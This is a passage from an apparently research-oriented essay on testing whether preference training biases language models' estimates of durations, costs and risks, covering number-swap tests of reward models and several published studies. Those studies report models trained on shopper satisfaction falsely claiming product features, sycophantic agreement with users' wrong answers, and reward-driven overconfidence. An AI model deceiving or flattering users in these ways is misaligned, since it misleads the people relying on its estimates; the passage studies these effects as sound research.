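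Testing the base model on questions with known outcomes would help to show whether the tuned model inherited its bias from pretraining or acquired it in post-training. If both models overestimate technology questions by 25 points, post-training didn't create the error. If the base model's average error is close to zero, inheritance is a much weaker explanation, but it's still possible because a base model can imitate many kinds of writer, and post-training may teach it to sound like one of them. Suppose the base model estimates 6 weeks for a job when completing a builder's brochure, 10 weeks for the same job in an engineer's report, and 14 in a client's complaint. A tuned model that answers 6 weeks may have learned to write like the brochure, in which case the low number came from pretraining text and post-training made it the default. Asking the base model each question in several kinds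 of document would show this range, and a tuned estimate well outside it would be hard to explain by inheritance.

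## Checking what raters and reward models favor

When a model's numbers shift at the preference stage, researchers can directly test whether raters or reward models favored the new numbers by changing only the number in an answer and seeing whether the score changes. The shift alone doesn't show that they did.

### Changing only the number

Suppose a model estimated how long a bathroom renovation would take, and the job actually took 10 weeks. A program can replace the estimate with 5, 7, 10, 14 or 20 weeks and leave every other word unchanged. The reward model then scores each version, and the researcher plots the score against the log of the ratio of the estimate to the true duration. The table shows how three invented reward models might score this answer if a typical bathroom renovation takes 7 weeks.

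| Estimate (weeks) | Log distance from the truth | Score, if the reward favors accuracy | Score, if it favors short estimates | Score, if it favors typical ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.69 | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| 7 | −0.36 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 14 | +0.34 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| 20 | +0.69 | 0.31 | 0.25 | −0.05 |

On this job, a reward for short estimates and a reward for typical ones both favor numbers that are too low. A job that took only 5 weeks would distinguish them, because a reward for typical estimates would still peak at 7 weeks, which would be too high. The test therefore needs jobs that ran both longer and shorter than usual. Even a good reward model can't predict events like a burst pipe, so its peak will differ from the actual duration on single jobs. If the peak is too low or too high on average over many jobs, that is evidence of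 a bias.

For probabilities, a reward model can easily score every whole percentage from 0% to 100%. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) describes a similar sweep, in which ten reward models scored every possible one-token answer to a prompt. Lower scores around 50% would suggest that the reward penalizes hedging. Sweeping inverted pairs of questions, one about success and one about failure, can also distinguish acquiescence from optimism. If the score rises with the number on both questions, the reward favors acquiescence. If it rises for success but falls for failure, the reward favors optimism. This test could help explain why post-training raised the paired totals of the Llama models that Cho and Koshiyama tested but lowered those of the Qwen models, though it would require access to the feedback that Meta and Alibaba used.

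Reward models may well score the true number only slightly higher than other numbers. According to *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), a reward model's scores for right and wrong answers to grade-school math problems overlapped substantially, and some right answers scored below wrong answers to the same problem. If a reward model often misjudges math answers that it could check, it is probably poor at scoring estimates of how long a renovation will take.

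No published study seems to have run this test on estimates of cost, risk or time. The closest is *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025), which tested how much the reward depended on the numbers in math questions by replacing them with random values and leaving the answers unchanged. A test for biased estimates has to change the answer while keeping the question the same.

### Ruling out other differences

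A new number can contradict the rest of the answer. If the text lists tasks that add up to 14 weeks and then concludes "about 8 weeks", a low score may only reflect the contradiction. One solution is to write two versions of the reasoning, one for a short job and one for a long job, and combine each with both numbers:

| Reasoning | Score with "8 weeks" | Score with "14 weeks" |
|---|---|---|
| Supports a short job | 2.0 | 1.1 |
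| Supports a long job | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Average | 1.45 | 1.35 |

In this invented example, the longer estimate scores only 0.1 points lower on average. A researcher who used only the reasoning for a short job would have measured a penalty of 0.9, nearly all of it for inconsistency.

Sometimes the whole answer depends on the number, as in a week-by-week schedule, and a language model has to rewrite the text to change it. Rewriting tends to change other things too. *RATE* (2024) gives the example of a text that began with a vowel, contained typos, and scored −7.6. A rewrite meant to change only the opening vowel also fixed the typos, and scored −5.6. A second rewrite restored the vowel and also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that the vowel lowered the score by 2 points, but comparing the two rewrites correctly suggests that it had no effect. A researcher can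 do the same with estimates by rewriting a 14-week schedule as an 8-week one, rewriting that back to 14 weeks, and comparing the two rewrites.

Reward models may also favor particular figures. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) uses the labels "low", "medium" and "high" instead of a scale from 0 to 10 because some reward models were biased toward specific points on such scales. Averaging scores over neighboring numbers, such as 13, 14 and 15 weeks, reduces this problem. The wording around each number should stay equally firm, since *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) raises the possibility that human annotators find confident statements more believable.

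### Comparing the reward with the training shift

The score's slope matters most over the range of answers the model gave before preference training. If the SFT checkpoint usually answers 14 weeks for jobs that take 10, even an accurate reward, which peaks at 10, will fall as answers increase around 14, and training will correct the error. The slope predicts which way the estimates will move, and comparing the peak with the true value shows whether that move corrects an error or introduces a bias.

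Suppose the reward falls by 0.1 for each unit on the log scale, the checkpoint's answers have an SD of 0.4 on that scale, and β, the strength of the drift penalty, is 0.05. The earlier formula for reward training then predicts a shift of −0.1 × 0.16/0.05 = −0.32, so estimates should fall by about 27%. If they fall by 25%, the reward is a good explanation for the drop, but if they fall by only 2%, the preference exists but hardly affected the model.

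A researcher who doesn't know β can still compare kinds of question. If the preference for certain numbers explains the shifts, the observed shift divided by the product of the slope and the variance should be roughly the same for roofs, software and medical risks. If the slopes for eight kinds of question are unrelated to the eight shifts, the preference is a poor explanation, however steep the slopes are.

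The swap test measures only the number's direct effect on the score. Calculating how the number and the score vary together across the checkpoint's own unedited answers can catch indirect effects, such as a reward for thoroughness that also lengthens estimates.

Models trained with DPO have no separate reward model to check. One can calculate an implied reward from how much more probable an answer became during training, but it will always agree with the training shift because it measures the same change. Independent evidence for these models has to come from the raters or the comparisons they made.

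### Raters with and without the outcome

Running the test with human raters can show whether they favor a number because they mind one kind of error less or because they think the number is more accurate. Suppose a renovation took 10 weeks, and raters choose between answers of 8 and 12.5 weeks, each wrong by a factor of 1.25. Raters who know the outcome can only be showing which kind of error they mind more, while raters who don't know it are also showing how long they think renovations take. If informed raters split evenly and uninformed raters favor 8 weeks, the uninformed raters probably think renovations are quicker than they are, rather than penalizing long estimates as such.

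Informed raters are less useful for judging single probabilities. Someone who knows that a restaurant closed will prefer a forecast of 90% to one of 30%, even if 30% was the best possible forecast. It would be better to tell raters that 30 of 100 similar restaurants closed.

If raters choose the lower number 60% of the time, about 200 independent comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting the preference. A rate of 55% requires about 780 comparisons, and 52% about 4,900. But the share of wins doesn't determine the difference in average reward. Shapira and colleagues show that this difference depends on the average log-odds of winning, at least when the reward model can fit the preferences exactly. If raters choose the lower number 60% of the time on nine pairs and 1% of the time on a tenth, the lower number has a lower average reward even though raters usually prefer it on nine of the ten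 pairs. Showing raters two answers that differ only in the number also draws their attention to it, so some pairs should differ in other ways too, as they do in real annotation.

*RLHS* tests whether learning how a purchase turned out changes people's ratings of a chatbot. The researchers trained one shopping chatbot on immediate feedback and another on feedback given after a simulated outcome, with a language model playing the shoppers. They then recruited 200 people to test the chatbots. After deciding whether to buy, participants rated the service out of 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirements, and everyone rated the service again.

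| Chatbot trained on | First rating | Rating after the outcome | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Feedback after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings were almost the same, so feedback at that point could hardly have distinguished the one that misled people from the one that didn't.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured the direction of the change in the same shopping setting. When the prompt didn't specify whether the cheapest product had the feature a customer wanted, Llama-3-8B claimed that it did in 20.9% of cases before training on immediate satisfaction and 84.5% after. When the prompt stated that the feature was missing, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. These increases are about 3.0 and 2.8 in log-odds, close to the constant shift expected from uneven penalties. The second increase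 also shows that stating the answer in the prompt is a safe control only if the model already reports it reliably. The results are strong evidence that feedback from uninformed raters can push claims in one direction, but the claims concerned product features that the chatbot could often look up, and the raters in training were simulated.

Raters' condition while they work is another possible source of bias. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose an audit of whether stress or distress during annotation changes what people reward. Using many raters would average out independent fluctuations but not a shared change. If half of the judgments come from exhausted raters who choose the reassuring number 60% of the time, and the other raters choose it 50% of the time, the data will favor that number 55% of the time however many people take part.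 The paper presents a hypothesis and a plan for a pilot study, but no results yet. A number-swap study could test the idea with little extra work by repeating some pairs at the start and end of a shift.

### Reward models that favor stated confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran a test closely related to the number-swap test. They took pairs of answers from a standard benchmark for reward models, with one answer in each pair marked as better ("chosen") and the other as worse ("rejected"). They added a line such as "Confidence: 8" to each answer, using a random number from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. The reward models consistently scored the same answer higher with high confidence than with low, even when it was a rejected answer.

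The trained models changed in the direction we would expect from this preference. Leng and colleagues used a set of common-sense questions to compare one model before and after PPO (proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning method in RLHF) and another before and after DPO (direct preference optimization). Before this training, the supervised fine-tuned models stated a range of confidence scores. Afterward, they mostly gave scores near the top of the scale.

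They then corrected the reward, which is a test of the explanation as well as a remedy. If the reward's preference for high scores caused the overconfidence, training without that preference should produce less of it. Their first method, PPO-M, retrains the reward model before PPO begins:

1. Take a chosen and a rejected answer to the same prompt.
2. Make two copies of each, one with a random high confidence score and one with a random low score.
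3. Train the reward model to score the chosen answer higher with high confidence, and the rejected answer higher with low confidence.
4. Run PPO with the retrained reward model.

Writing R for the reward, c and r for the chosen and rejected answers, and h and l for high and low confidence, step 3 minimizes

−[ln σ(R(c, h) − R(c, l)) + ln σ(R(r, l) − R(r, h))],

where σ is the function that turns log-odds into a probability. This doesn't require the true answer to any question, though it does rely on chosen answers being right more often than rejected ones. Leng and colleagues also added these terms to the DPO objective, which lowered calibration error there too.

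The second method, PPO-C, keeps the original reward model. It deletes the confidence score from the answer, obtains the reward r̂ for what remains, and compares this with a running average Δ of recent rewards. The final reward is

r = r̂ + 2 × (r̂ − Δ) × (s − 0.5),

where s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. With a running average of 1.0, an answer that scores 1.5 gets 1.9 if the model states 90% confidence and 1.2 if it states 20%. An answer that scores 0.5 gets 0.1 at 90% and 0.8 at 20%. High confidence therefore pays only on answers that score above average.

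The table gives the expected calibration error for Llama3-8B when it answered without written reasoning. The third column of results is a control. As in PPO-M, a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence score, but training used the original reward model.

| Questions | SFT | Ordinary PPO | PPO with confidence prompts | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.895 | 0.839 | 0.803 |
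| Science | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| Common sense | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.222 | 0.121 | 0.046 |
| Common misconceptions | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.548 | 0.399 | 0.349 |
| Counting objects | 0.505 | 0.508 | 0.497 | 0.479 | 0.441 |
| Professional knowledge | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.495 | 0.385 | 0.332 |

The paper describes ordinary PPO as harming calibration, but for this model the calibration error fell on four of the six sets, and on five of the six with written reasoning. This is partly because PPO also made the model more accurate. When a model is overconfident throughout, its calibration error is its average confidence minus its accuracy, so its average confidence can be found by adding the two. On the math problems with written reasoning, accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and the error fell from 0.437 to 0.257, which implies that average confidence rose slightly, from about 98.5% to 99.6%.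 Studies of whether training shifts the numbers a model states should therefore report the average number as well as the calibration error.

The comparison between PPO-M and the control gives the best evidence about the cause, since only the reward model differs. PPO-M had the lower error on all six sets, and the same was true for Mistral-7B. However, PPO-M also rewards low confidence on rejected answers, so it does more than remove the preference for high confidence. A more neutral test would use r̂ alone, so that stated confidence didn't affect the reward.

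The correction mostly lowered the general level of confidence. On the common-sense questions, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better after PPO-M (0.557) or PPO-C (0.584) than after SFT (0.589), on a measure where 0.5 is chance. One would expect this if the correction removed an upward push on confidence without adding information about which answers were right.

### Hedged answers, and corrections that cause new problems

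*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that a public reward model scored plain openings such as "The answer is" 4.03 on average, emphatically certain ones 0.82, and hedged ones such as "I think it's" −1.86. In the human comparisons used to train the reward model, people chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones, and they also preferred plain texts to emphatic ones. The raters apparently disliked uncertainty but did not particularly like certainty.

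Newer reward models still favor confident wording. Fein and colleagues tested five, including one that led a major benchmark, by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. All five preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was direct, the models' accuracy at choosing the correct one dropped by 22.6% on average. Fein and colleagues reduced this bias by removing the direction in the reward model's activations that separates hedged from direct answers.

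A dislike of hedging could make models omit ranges from estimates of cost and time, but it doesn't favor high or low estimates, since "8 weeks" and "perhaps 8 weeks" contain the same number. If reward models treat a probability such as 30% as a hedge, this dislike could also push probabilities toward 0 or 100%, which would make most serious risks look smaller. But Fein and colleagues studied questions with checkable answers, and neither they nor Leng and colleagues varied a forecast.

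A trained model also doesn't always pick up its reward model's preference. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with one of the five reward models from the hedging study, and the model's stated confidence stayed at its starting level. This may be because the model had already gone through post-training, or because the training prompts rarely asked for a confidence score. In Leng and colleagues' experiment, calibration was usually worse when the PPO prompts asked for a confidence score. If the same is true of forecasts, preference training will bias them most when many of its prompts ask for estimates.

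In the same experiment, Lamparth and colleagues repeated the training with a penalty on long answers. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions, while its score on the multiple-choice exam MMLU didn't change. The pattern held across four random seeds for each penalty strength. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, because the training pressure moved from length to confidence.

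They also prove that no score on a fixed set of test answers can show whether a correction removed the bias or moved it elsewhere, because the trained model produces different answers from those in the test set. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to tell. A developer who removes a preference for short timelines should therefore rerun the number-swap test on the new model's own answers and check whether it has started to reassure people in some other way, such as by listing fewer risks.

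### Estimates that follow the user's hopes

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with what a user believes or wants. The direction of this bias depends on the user, so it can be large and still average zero across users. To measure it, a researcher can ask each question in three separate conversations, one in which the user hopes for a high number, one in which the user hopes for a low number, and one in which the user expresses no hope. For example, if the question is how long a job will take, a contractor who wants a bigger budget might hope for a long estimate, and a homeowner with a baby on the way might hope for a short one.

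If the answers are 12.5, 8 and 10 weeks, sycophancy moves the estimate by 0.22 on the log scale in either direction, and any bias in the neutral answer comes from something else. Repeating the test on the checkpoint from before preference training shows how much of the sycophancy and of the other bias came from that training. Sycophancy can still bias the average. If 80% of users hope for a short job and the rest for a long one, the estimates will be about 12% lower on average than the neutral ones, even though the model favors neither direction by itself.

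This test works better if the user states a hope rather than a belief. *BASIL* (2025), which measures sycophancy as a change in log-odds, points out that a user's stated belief can count as evidence. A plumber who expects the job to take 12 weeks may well know something relevant, and a good forecaster would take that into account. The test also needs a version in which the number appears but isn't the user's, for example in a note about another job. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models frequently move toward an answer in the prompt whether or not it is presented as the user's belief. A shift of the same size in both versions would suggest that the model is mostly copying a nearby number rather than trying to please the user.

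The number-swap test can use the same three prompts. A reward model rewards sycophancy if it gives higher scores to low numbers when the user hopes for a low one and to high numbers when the user hopes for a high one. When Shapira and colleagues scored answers to factual questions, agreeing with the user's mistake got the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, each only on questions it got right when the user gave no opinion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favored it in 24 to 63% of cases. The bias may be worse for forecasts, because raters have no known answer to check them against.

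Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers. For example, a homeowner may reward the quote they were hoping for, which a stranger has no reason to do. Having prompt writers and strangers rate the same pairs of answers would test this.

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, April 2026) reports an experiment that trained sycophancy on purpose. Qwen3-8B received a reward of +1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it and +0.2 for hedging, plus up to 0.5 for confident language. Despite the title, the experiment found no collapse in calibration. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, the expected calibration error was 0.097 before training and 0.103 after it, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.38). The sycophancy-trained model also did not differ significantly from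 a model trained on correct trivia answers, which scored 0.099 (p = 0.41).

The result is weak evidence about whether feedback can bias estimates. Sahoo notes that training was short and used one model, which showed some resistance, since the original model had corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts. The test also measured confidence in exam answers instead of agreement with a user, and sycophancy should have little effect when there is no user opinion to follow. Testing the model with users who favored different answers would have been much more informative.

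### Planting a bias of known size

The decisive experiment extends the earlier design, in which copies of one SFT checkpoint differ only in their feedback. The researcher trains the copies on estimates for finished jobs, builds penalties of known size into the rewards, and checks whether the measurements recover them. The first copy loses three times as much reward for an underestimate as for an overestimate of the same size on the log scale. The second copy has the opposite penalty, and the third has equal penalties. The fourth copy earns more reward for longer answers, whatever number they give, to test whether a side effect could be misread as a direct preference. A second team, which doesn't know which copy is which, then measures the training shift and the signed error on new jobs and runs the number-swap test on each reward.

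If training takes full effect, the estimates should be too high on 75% of jobs for the first copy and 25% for the second. The second team can work backwards from these shares to the penalties. A copy that stays close to its starting point will move only part of the way toward these shares. If the first copy's estimates are too high on only 65% of jobs, for example, the team will infer a penalty of 1.9 to 1 instead of 3 to 1. Planting penalties of several sizes, such as 1.5, 3 and 6 to 1, would show how far the method understates the true ratio.

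The method fails if it gets the direction of the planted effect wrong, or if it detects a bias in the copy with equal penalties. If it succeeds, the researcher can repeat the experiment under more realistic conditions, with raters who don't know the outcome, compare whole answers, and notice the number only some of the time. The planted effect will shrink, and at some size the method will stop detecting it. That size is the smallest bias the researcher can rule out when the method detects no bias in a commercial model.

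## Reading real estimates of risk, time and cost

Researchers have collected model estimates of AI catastrophe, cyberattacks, illness and how long tasks take, but mostly not to test feedback training. They usually compare a finished assistant's estimates with those of experts or doctors, or with measured times. At best, such a comparison shows that the estimates are biased. It can't show that training changed them or that feedback was the cause.

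### The chance of an AI catastrophe

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) reports a survey of 241 models from 33 developers. In November 2026, each model gave the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Kauk compared these answers with those 1,321 AI researchers gave to the same question in 2023.

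| Group | Median | Mean | Middle 90% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 10.0% | 10.2% | 3.5% to 15.8% |
| Researchers | 5% | 16.2% | 0% to 70% |

The models' typical answer is twice the researchers' median but 6 points below their mean, so whether the models seem to exaggerate this risk or understate it depends on which of the two you compare them with. The researchers' mean is higher than their median because a minority of them gave very high probabilities, which hardly any models did.

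The researchers' answers are a doubtful standard for judging the models. The researchers answered three years before the models, so a difference might come from AI progress in between. The models may also have read about the survey, since 18% of their explanations mentioned polls, researchers, forecasters or other experts. If published polls shaped the models' answers, agreement with a poll is poor evidence that those answers are right.

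Kauk asked each model the question five times at each of its reasoning settings, and calculated the share of the variation that came from lasting differences between models and settings rather than from noise. The share was 0.54 for single answers and 0.85 for averages of five, matching the standard formula for averaging, 5 × 0.54/(1 + 4 × 0.54) = 0.85. Averages of five are therefore fairly good at distinguishing a model that usually answers 6% from one that usually answers 12%, but they don't show that either model is right. If every answer had been a third as large, both shares would have been unchanged, but the median would have been 3.3%.

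Agreement between models isn't evidence of accuracy. The models' answers had a standard deviation of 4.6 points, compared with 23 for the researchers, and it was smaller among models released since March 2026 (3.4) than among older ones (5.5). Kauk notes that a reward for typical answers or shared training text could narrow the range in this way. Estimates also rose with price, from 7.0% for a typical model at the low end of the price range to 13.2% at the high end. The higher figure may be better informed if price reflects capability, but expensive models may also have had different post-training.

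The survey supports none of the three claims about training. Its question has no deadline, so it can never resolve as "no", and the survey included no base models. Testing the second claim would be cheap, since the whole survey cost about $35 and 119 of the models have open weights. Where a base version exists, a researcher could give it the question as an unfinished sentence and measure how far its estimate differs from the trained model's. Both versions should also estimate the chance that humanity avoids such an outcome, because Kauk asked only about the bad outcome, and a high estimate could reflect either alarm or a tendency to agree with the question.

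### Simulated experts on cyberattacks

In a Delphi study, experts give estimates, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise. A language model can play all the experts, each with a different professional background. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) compared estimates from nine cybersecurity experts with those from five characters played by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both groups estimated how AI would change the risk of ransomware attacks on smaller businesses.

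The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, were often lower, by up to 70%. Total risk is the number of attackers times the attempts per attacker times the chance of success times the damage, so these gaps multiply. If the three quantities were each 55% lower and the probability was the same, the total would be about an eleventh (0.45³) of the human figure. In some comparisons, the human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times as large as the simulated experts' estimate.

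That looks like a tendency to reassure, but some low totals have another cause. In two other scenarios, the simulated experts' answers implied that current AI would reduce the expected damage. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to remarks about AI tools getting in attackers' way, and partly to ranges that were too narrow and symmetric. They calculate the mean of a quantity as (a + 4m + b)/6, where m is the most likely value and a and b are the limits of the fitted distribution. If an attack most likely costs $2 million, with limits of $1 million and $20 million, the mean is $4.8 million. Lowering the upper limit to $4 million cuts the mean to $2.2 million, although the most likely cost hasn't changed. A low total produced this way would reflect overconfidence about the range.

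Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, repeated the ransomware study with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and traced another gap to the wording. The briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and a typical payment of $550,000 among those who do. The question was about the size of the payment when a victim pays, but four of the five simulated experts on each panel multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. When Lorenz and Fritz specified which amount they meant, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median at every level of AI capability. Opus 4.1's estimates were close to the human figures at the lowest level and 1.7 times as high at the highest. The misreading had lowered the starting figure by 70%, which is also the largest shortfall that Murray and colleagues report. A similar misreading may have contributed to their result, though they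 used a different model and prompt.

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated a March 2025 study in which Malcolm Murray and others had asked two panels of experts how likely attackers were to develop working malware with the help of increasingly capable AI. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from panel A's by 5.0 points on average. Opus 4.1's were systematically higher and differed by 12.8 points on average. But the two panels differed by 16.6 points, with panel B lower, so GPT-5.1 must have been at least 16.6 − 5.0 = 11.6 points away from panel B on average. If the original study had recruited only panel B, both models would have seemed to overestimate the risk.

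Human panels can be wrong as well as divided. Murray and colleagues describe an expert who apparently overlooked the starting value and gave an estimate three times lower, although AI help was supposed to raise it. But the human experts in the March 2025 study noticed a flaw that the models may have missed. One task had taken people a long time to solve but was not especially difficult. The models gave this task much more weight than the humans did, and estimated a 51 to 61% chance of success, while the humans estimated 30 to 39%.

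Experts serve as the reference because there is little data on harm that can be linked directly to AI (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*). In a bias test, a gap between a model's estimate and an expert panel's can therefore come from an error in either.

The models gave lower estimates of sea-level rise than the experts did. A panel in a 2019 study expected melting ice sheets to add about 120 mm to sea level by 2050 under strong warming, while both models estimated about 65 mm. When Lorenz and Fritz added observations from after 2018 to the briefing, GPT-5.1's estimates for the various years and scenarios fell by 11 to 28%, moving further from the experts' estimates. If the new observations are informative, the experts' error may explain some of the gap. The same models' estimates can look cautious about cyberattacks and reassuring about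 ice, so results on one subject are a poor guide to results on another.

Lorenz and Fritz's best evidence on accuracy comes from questions with known answers. They hid an AI agent's success rate on a security benchmark and asked the models to estimate it from other agents' results. The expected calibration error (ECE) was between 1.6 and 4.1 points for GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1. The average signed error can't be larger than the ECE when both use the same weights, so any overall bias was at most about 4 points. This is good evidence against a large bias on questions where the prompt supplies comparable results. It doesn't show whether models are biased when they estimate how many criminals will use AI.

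Simulated panels also contain fewer distinct opinions than they appear to. In the ransomware study, different characters played by one model initially differed by 2.4 points, while the same character played by different models differed by 4.8. After the discussion round, these differences were 0.5 and 4.4 points. Adding characters can't average out a bias they all share through the model, and neither study tested an earlier checkpoint to find out where such a bias would come from.

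### High-risk patients and unnecessary care

Two studies from September 2026 suggest that models often err on the side of caution in medicine, but the studies measured labels and recommendations, not probabilities. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four models the records of 768 women and asked whether each woman's risk of developing diabetes was HIGH or LOW. The records include whether she developed it within five years. The last column of the table applies signal detection theory's formula for the criterion, which is negative when a model leans towards answering HIGH.

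| Model | Answered HIGH, diabetes developed | Answered HIGH, no diabetes | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98% | 72% | −1.32 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 95% | 62% | −0.98 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93% | 53% | −0.78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88% | 51% | −0.60 |

Every model answered HIGH for more than half of the women who did not develop diabetes. That may not be a mistake, because the prompt didn't define "high". As with the student who might drop out, the right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. It is about 5% if missing a case is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and about 95% if a false alarm is 20 times as bad as a missed case.

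Liu and colleagues therefore told the models how bad each type of error was, and varied this. A model should move toward HIGH when a missed case is made worse and toward LOW when a false alarm is made worse. Only 2 of 12 combinations of model and wording did both when that error went from 2 to 20 times as bad as the other. These were the two larger models with the original wording, and both failed when the researchers paraphrased it. Telling the models that the two errors were equally bad typically moved them toward LOW. Perhaps they had been acting as if missed cases were worse, though any mention of false alarms might have had this effect.

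The models held useful information about risk, since probes trained on their activations ranked the patients about as well as ordinary statistical classifiers do. They probably had trouble turning that information into a label. It's not clear that post-training created the lean toward HIGH. Cho and Koshiyama found that post-training raised the paired totals of both Llama models but lowered the total of Qwen2.5-7B, the model that leaned most toward HIGH here.

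*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with ten physicians on triage, the decision about how much care a patient needs. They decided whether patients could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did. The standard was the majority vote of three physicians, which probably makes physicians whose own votes are part of it look more accurate than they are. Even if three people voted at random, each would agree with the majority three quarters of the time.

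A model can be too cautious because it overestimates a probability or because its threshold for acting is too low. Suppose a patient with a cough has a 3% chance of pneumonia, and a doctor would recommend a visit at 5%. One model estimates 6% and uses the doctor's threshold, while another estimates 3% and recommends a visit above 2%. Both recommend a visit, but only the first has a biased estimate. Asking each model for the probability separately from its recommendation would distinguish the two cases.

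Gourabathina and colleagues recorded only the models' decisions. They suggest that training for helpfulness, harmlessness or human preferences may explain some of the behavior, but this is conjecture because they tested no earlier checkpoints. When they made patients' descriptions more emotional or colloquial, the accuracy of GPT-4o's recommendations fell by 10 points and that of Qwen2.5-32B's by 16. Researchers who test a model only on tidy case summaries could therefore misjudge how it treats worried patients.

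By contrast, Liu and colleagues cite a test by Ramaswamy and others in which ChatGPT Health recommended too little care in 52% of emergencies. The choice of cases may explain some of the difference. A model can only err toward too little care in a true emergency, and only toward too much for someone who needs none. Even a model that chose at random would therefore look reckless in the first group and overcautious in the second.

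### How long a task will take

Durations provide better evidence of bias because a researcher can time the task. Garikaparthi found that, across 68 tasks, the two OpenAI models' estimates of their own run time were four to seven times too long. The table shows the estimate divided by the actual time.

| Model | Median ratio | Mean ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.11 | 7.03 |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 | 4.41 |
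| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 2.66 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | 1.48 |

For the two smaller models, the typical estimate was too short, although a few very long ones pulled the mean above 1.

The ratio also depends on how fast the model runs. When Garikaparthi asked models how long a finished task had taken, GPT-4o's answers averaged 42 seconds for work that took 8, while OLMo3-7B's averaged 30 seconds for work that took 27. The answers are much closer together than the actual times, so much of the difference in error came from speed. GPT-5's median ratio fell from 7.8 with minimal reasoning to 3.8 with high reasoning effort, because the work took longer. Faster hardware would make these models look more biased even if their answers stayed the same.

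The same pattern appears with newer models and longer tasks. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, October 2026) tested agents, which are models that carry out work with software tools. Each agent forecast how long it would need for 222 tasks, from exam questions to research projects, and then did them in separate runs without a time limit.

| Agent | Median forecast | Median run time | Typical forecast ÷ run time | Forecasts that were too high |
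|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 3 | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 1.4 | 66% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 1.3 | 63% |

All three agents had the same median forecast. Fable's forecasts were the least biased, but this seems to be largely because it worked for longer. Each agent's forecasts rose roughly in proportion to its run times, and Sol's forecasts were about three times too high throughout. These results support the first claim, that the estimates are biased, for these agents under these running conditions.

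Claude Fable 5 and Sol give clearly different time estimates for themselves and for people, so although pretraining text may mostly record how long people take, the models aren't just repeating those durations. In an earlier experiment with 4,100 separate sessions, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked both models how long a task would take "you", a frontier AI agent, or a skilled human professional. Fable's estimates for the professional were about four times as long as for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. Replacing "complete" with "finish" changed the estimates by only about 10%, and replacing "a skilled human professional" with "a human expert" changed them by about 3%.

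Language models may still start from a human duration and shorten it too little. If a report takes a person an hour and an agent five minutes, dividing the hour by three gives 20 minutes, four times the agent's actual time. A base model could learn this habit from text without any feedback. Feedback could also raise estimates if raters liked work that finished ahead of schedule, or lower them if raters disliked waiting. Neither study included base models or measured what raters prefer.

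The models also lacked information. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents how long a finished run had taken, Sol was typically off by a factor of 1.07 if the transcript contained timestamps and other clues, and by a factor of 5.38 if they were removed. This fits with the errors coming from ignorance, but it doesn't rule out an effect of feedback, because reward training should also have little influence on a number the model can read in the transcript.

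Researchers could help separate the explanations by asking a model about both kinds of duration before and after preference training. If the model started adjusting too little from human time to its own only during that training, feedback would be a much stronger candidate. OLMo 3 would suit this test because researchers can download checkpoints from several stages of its training.

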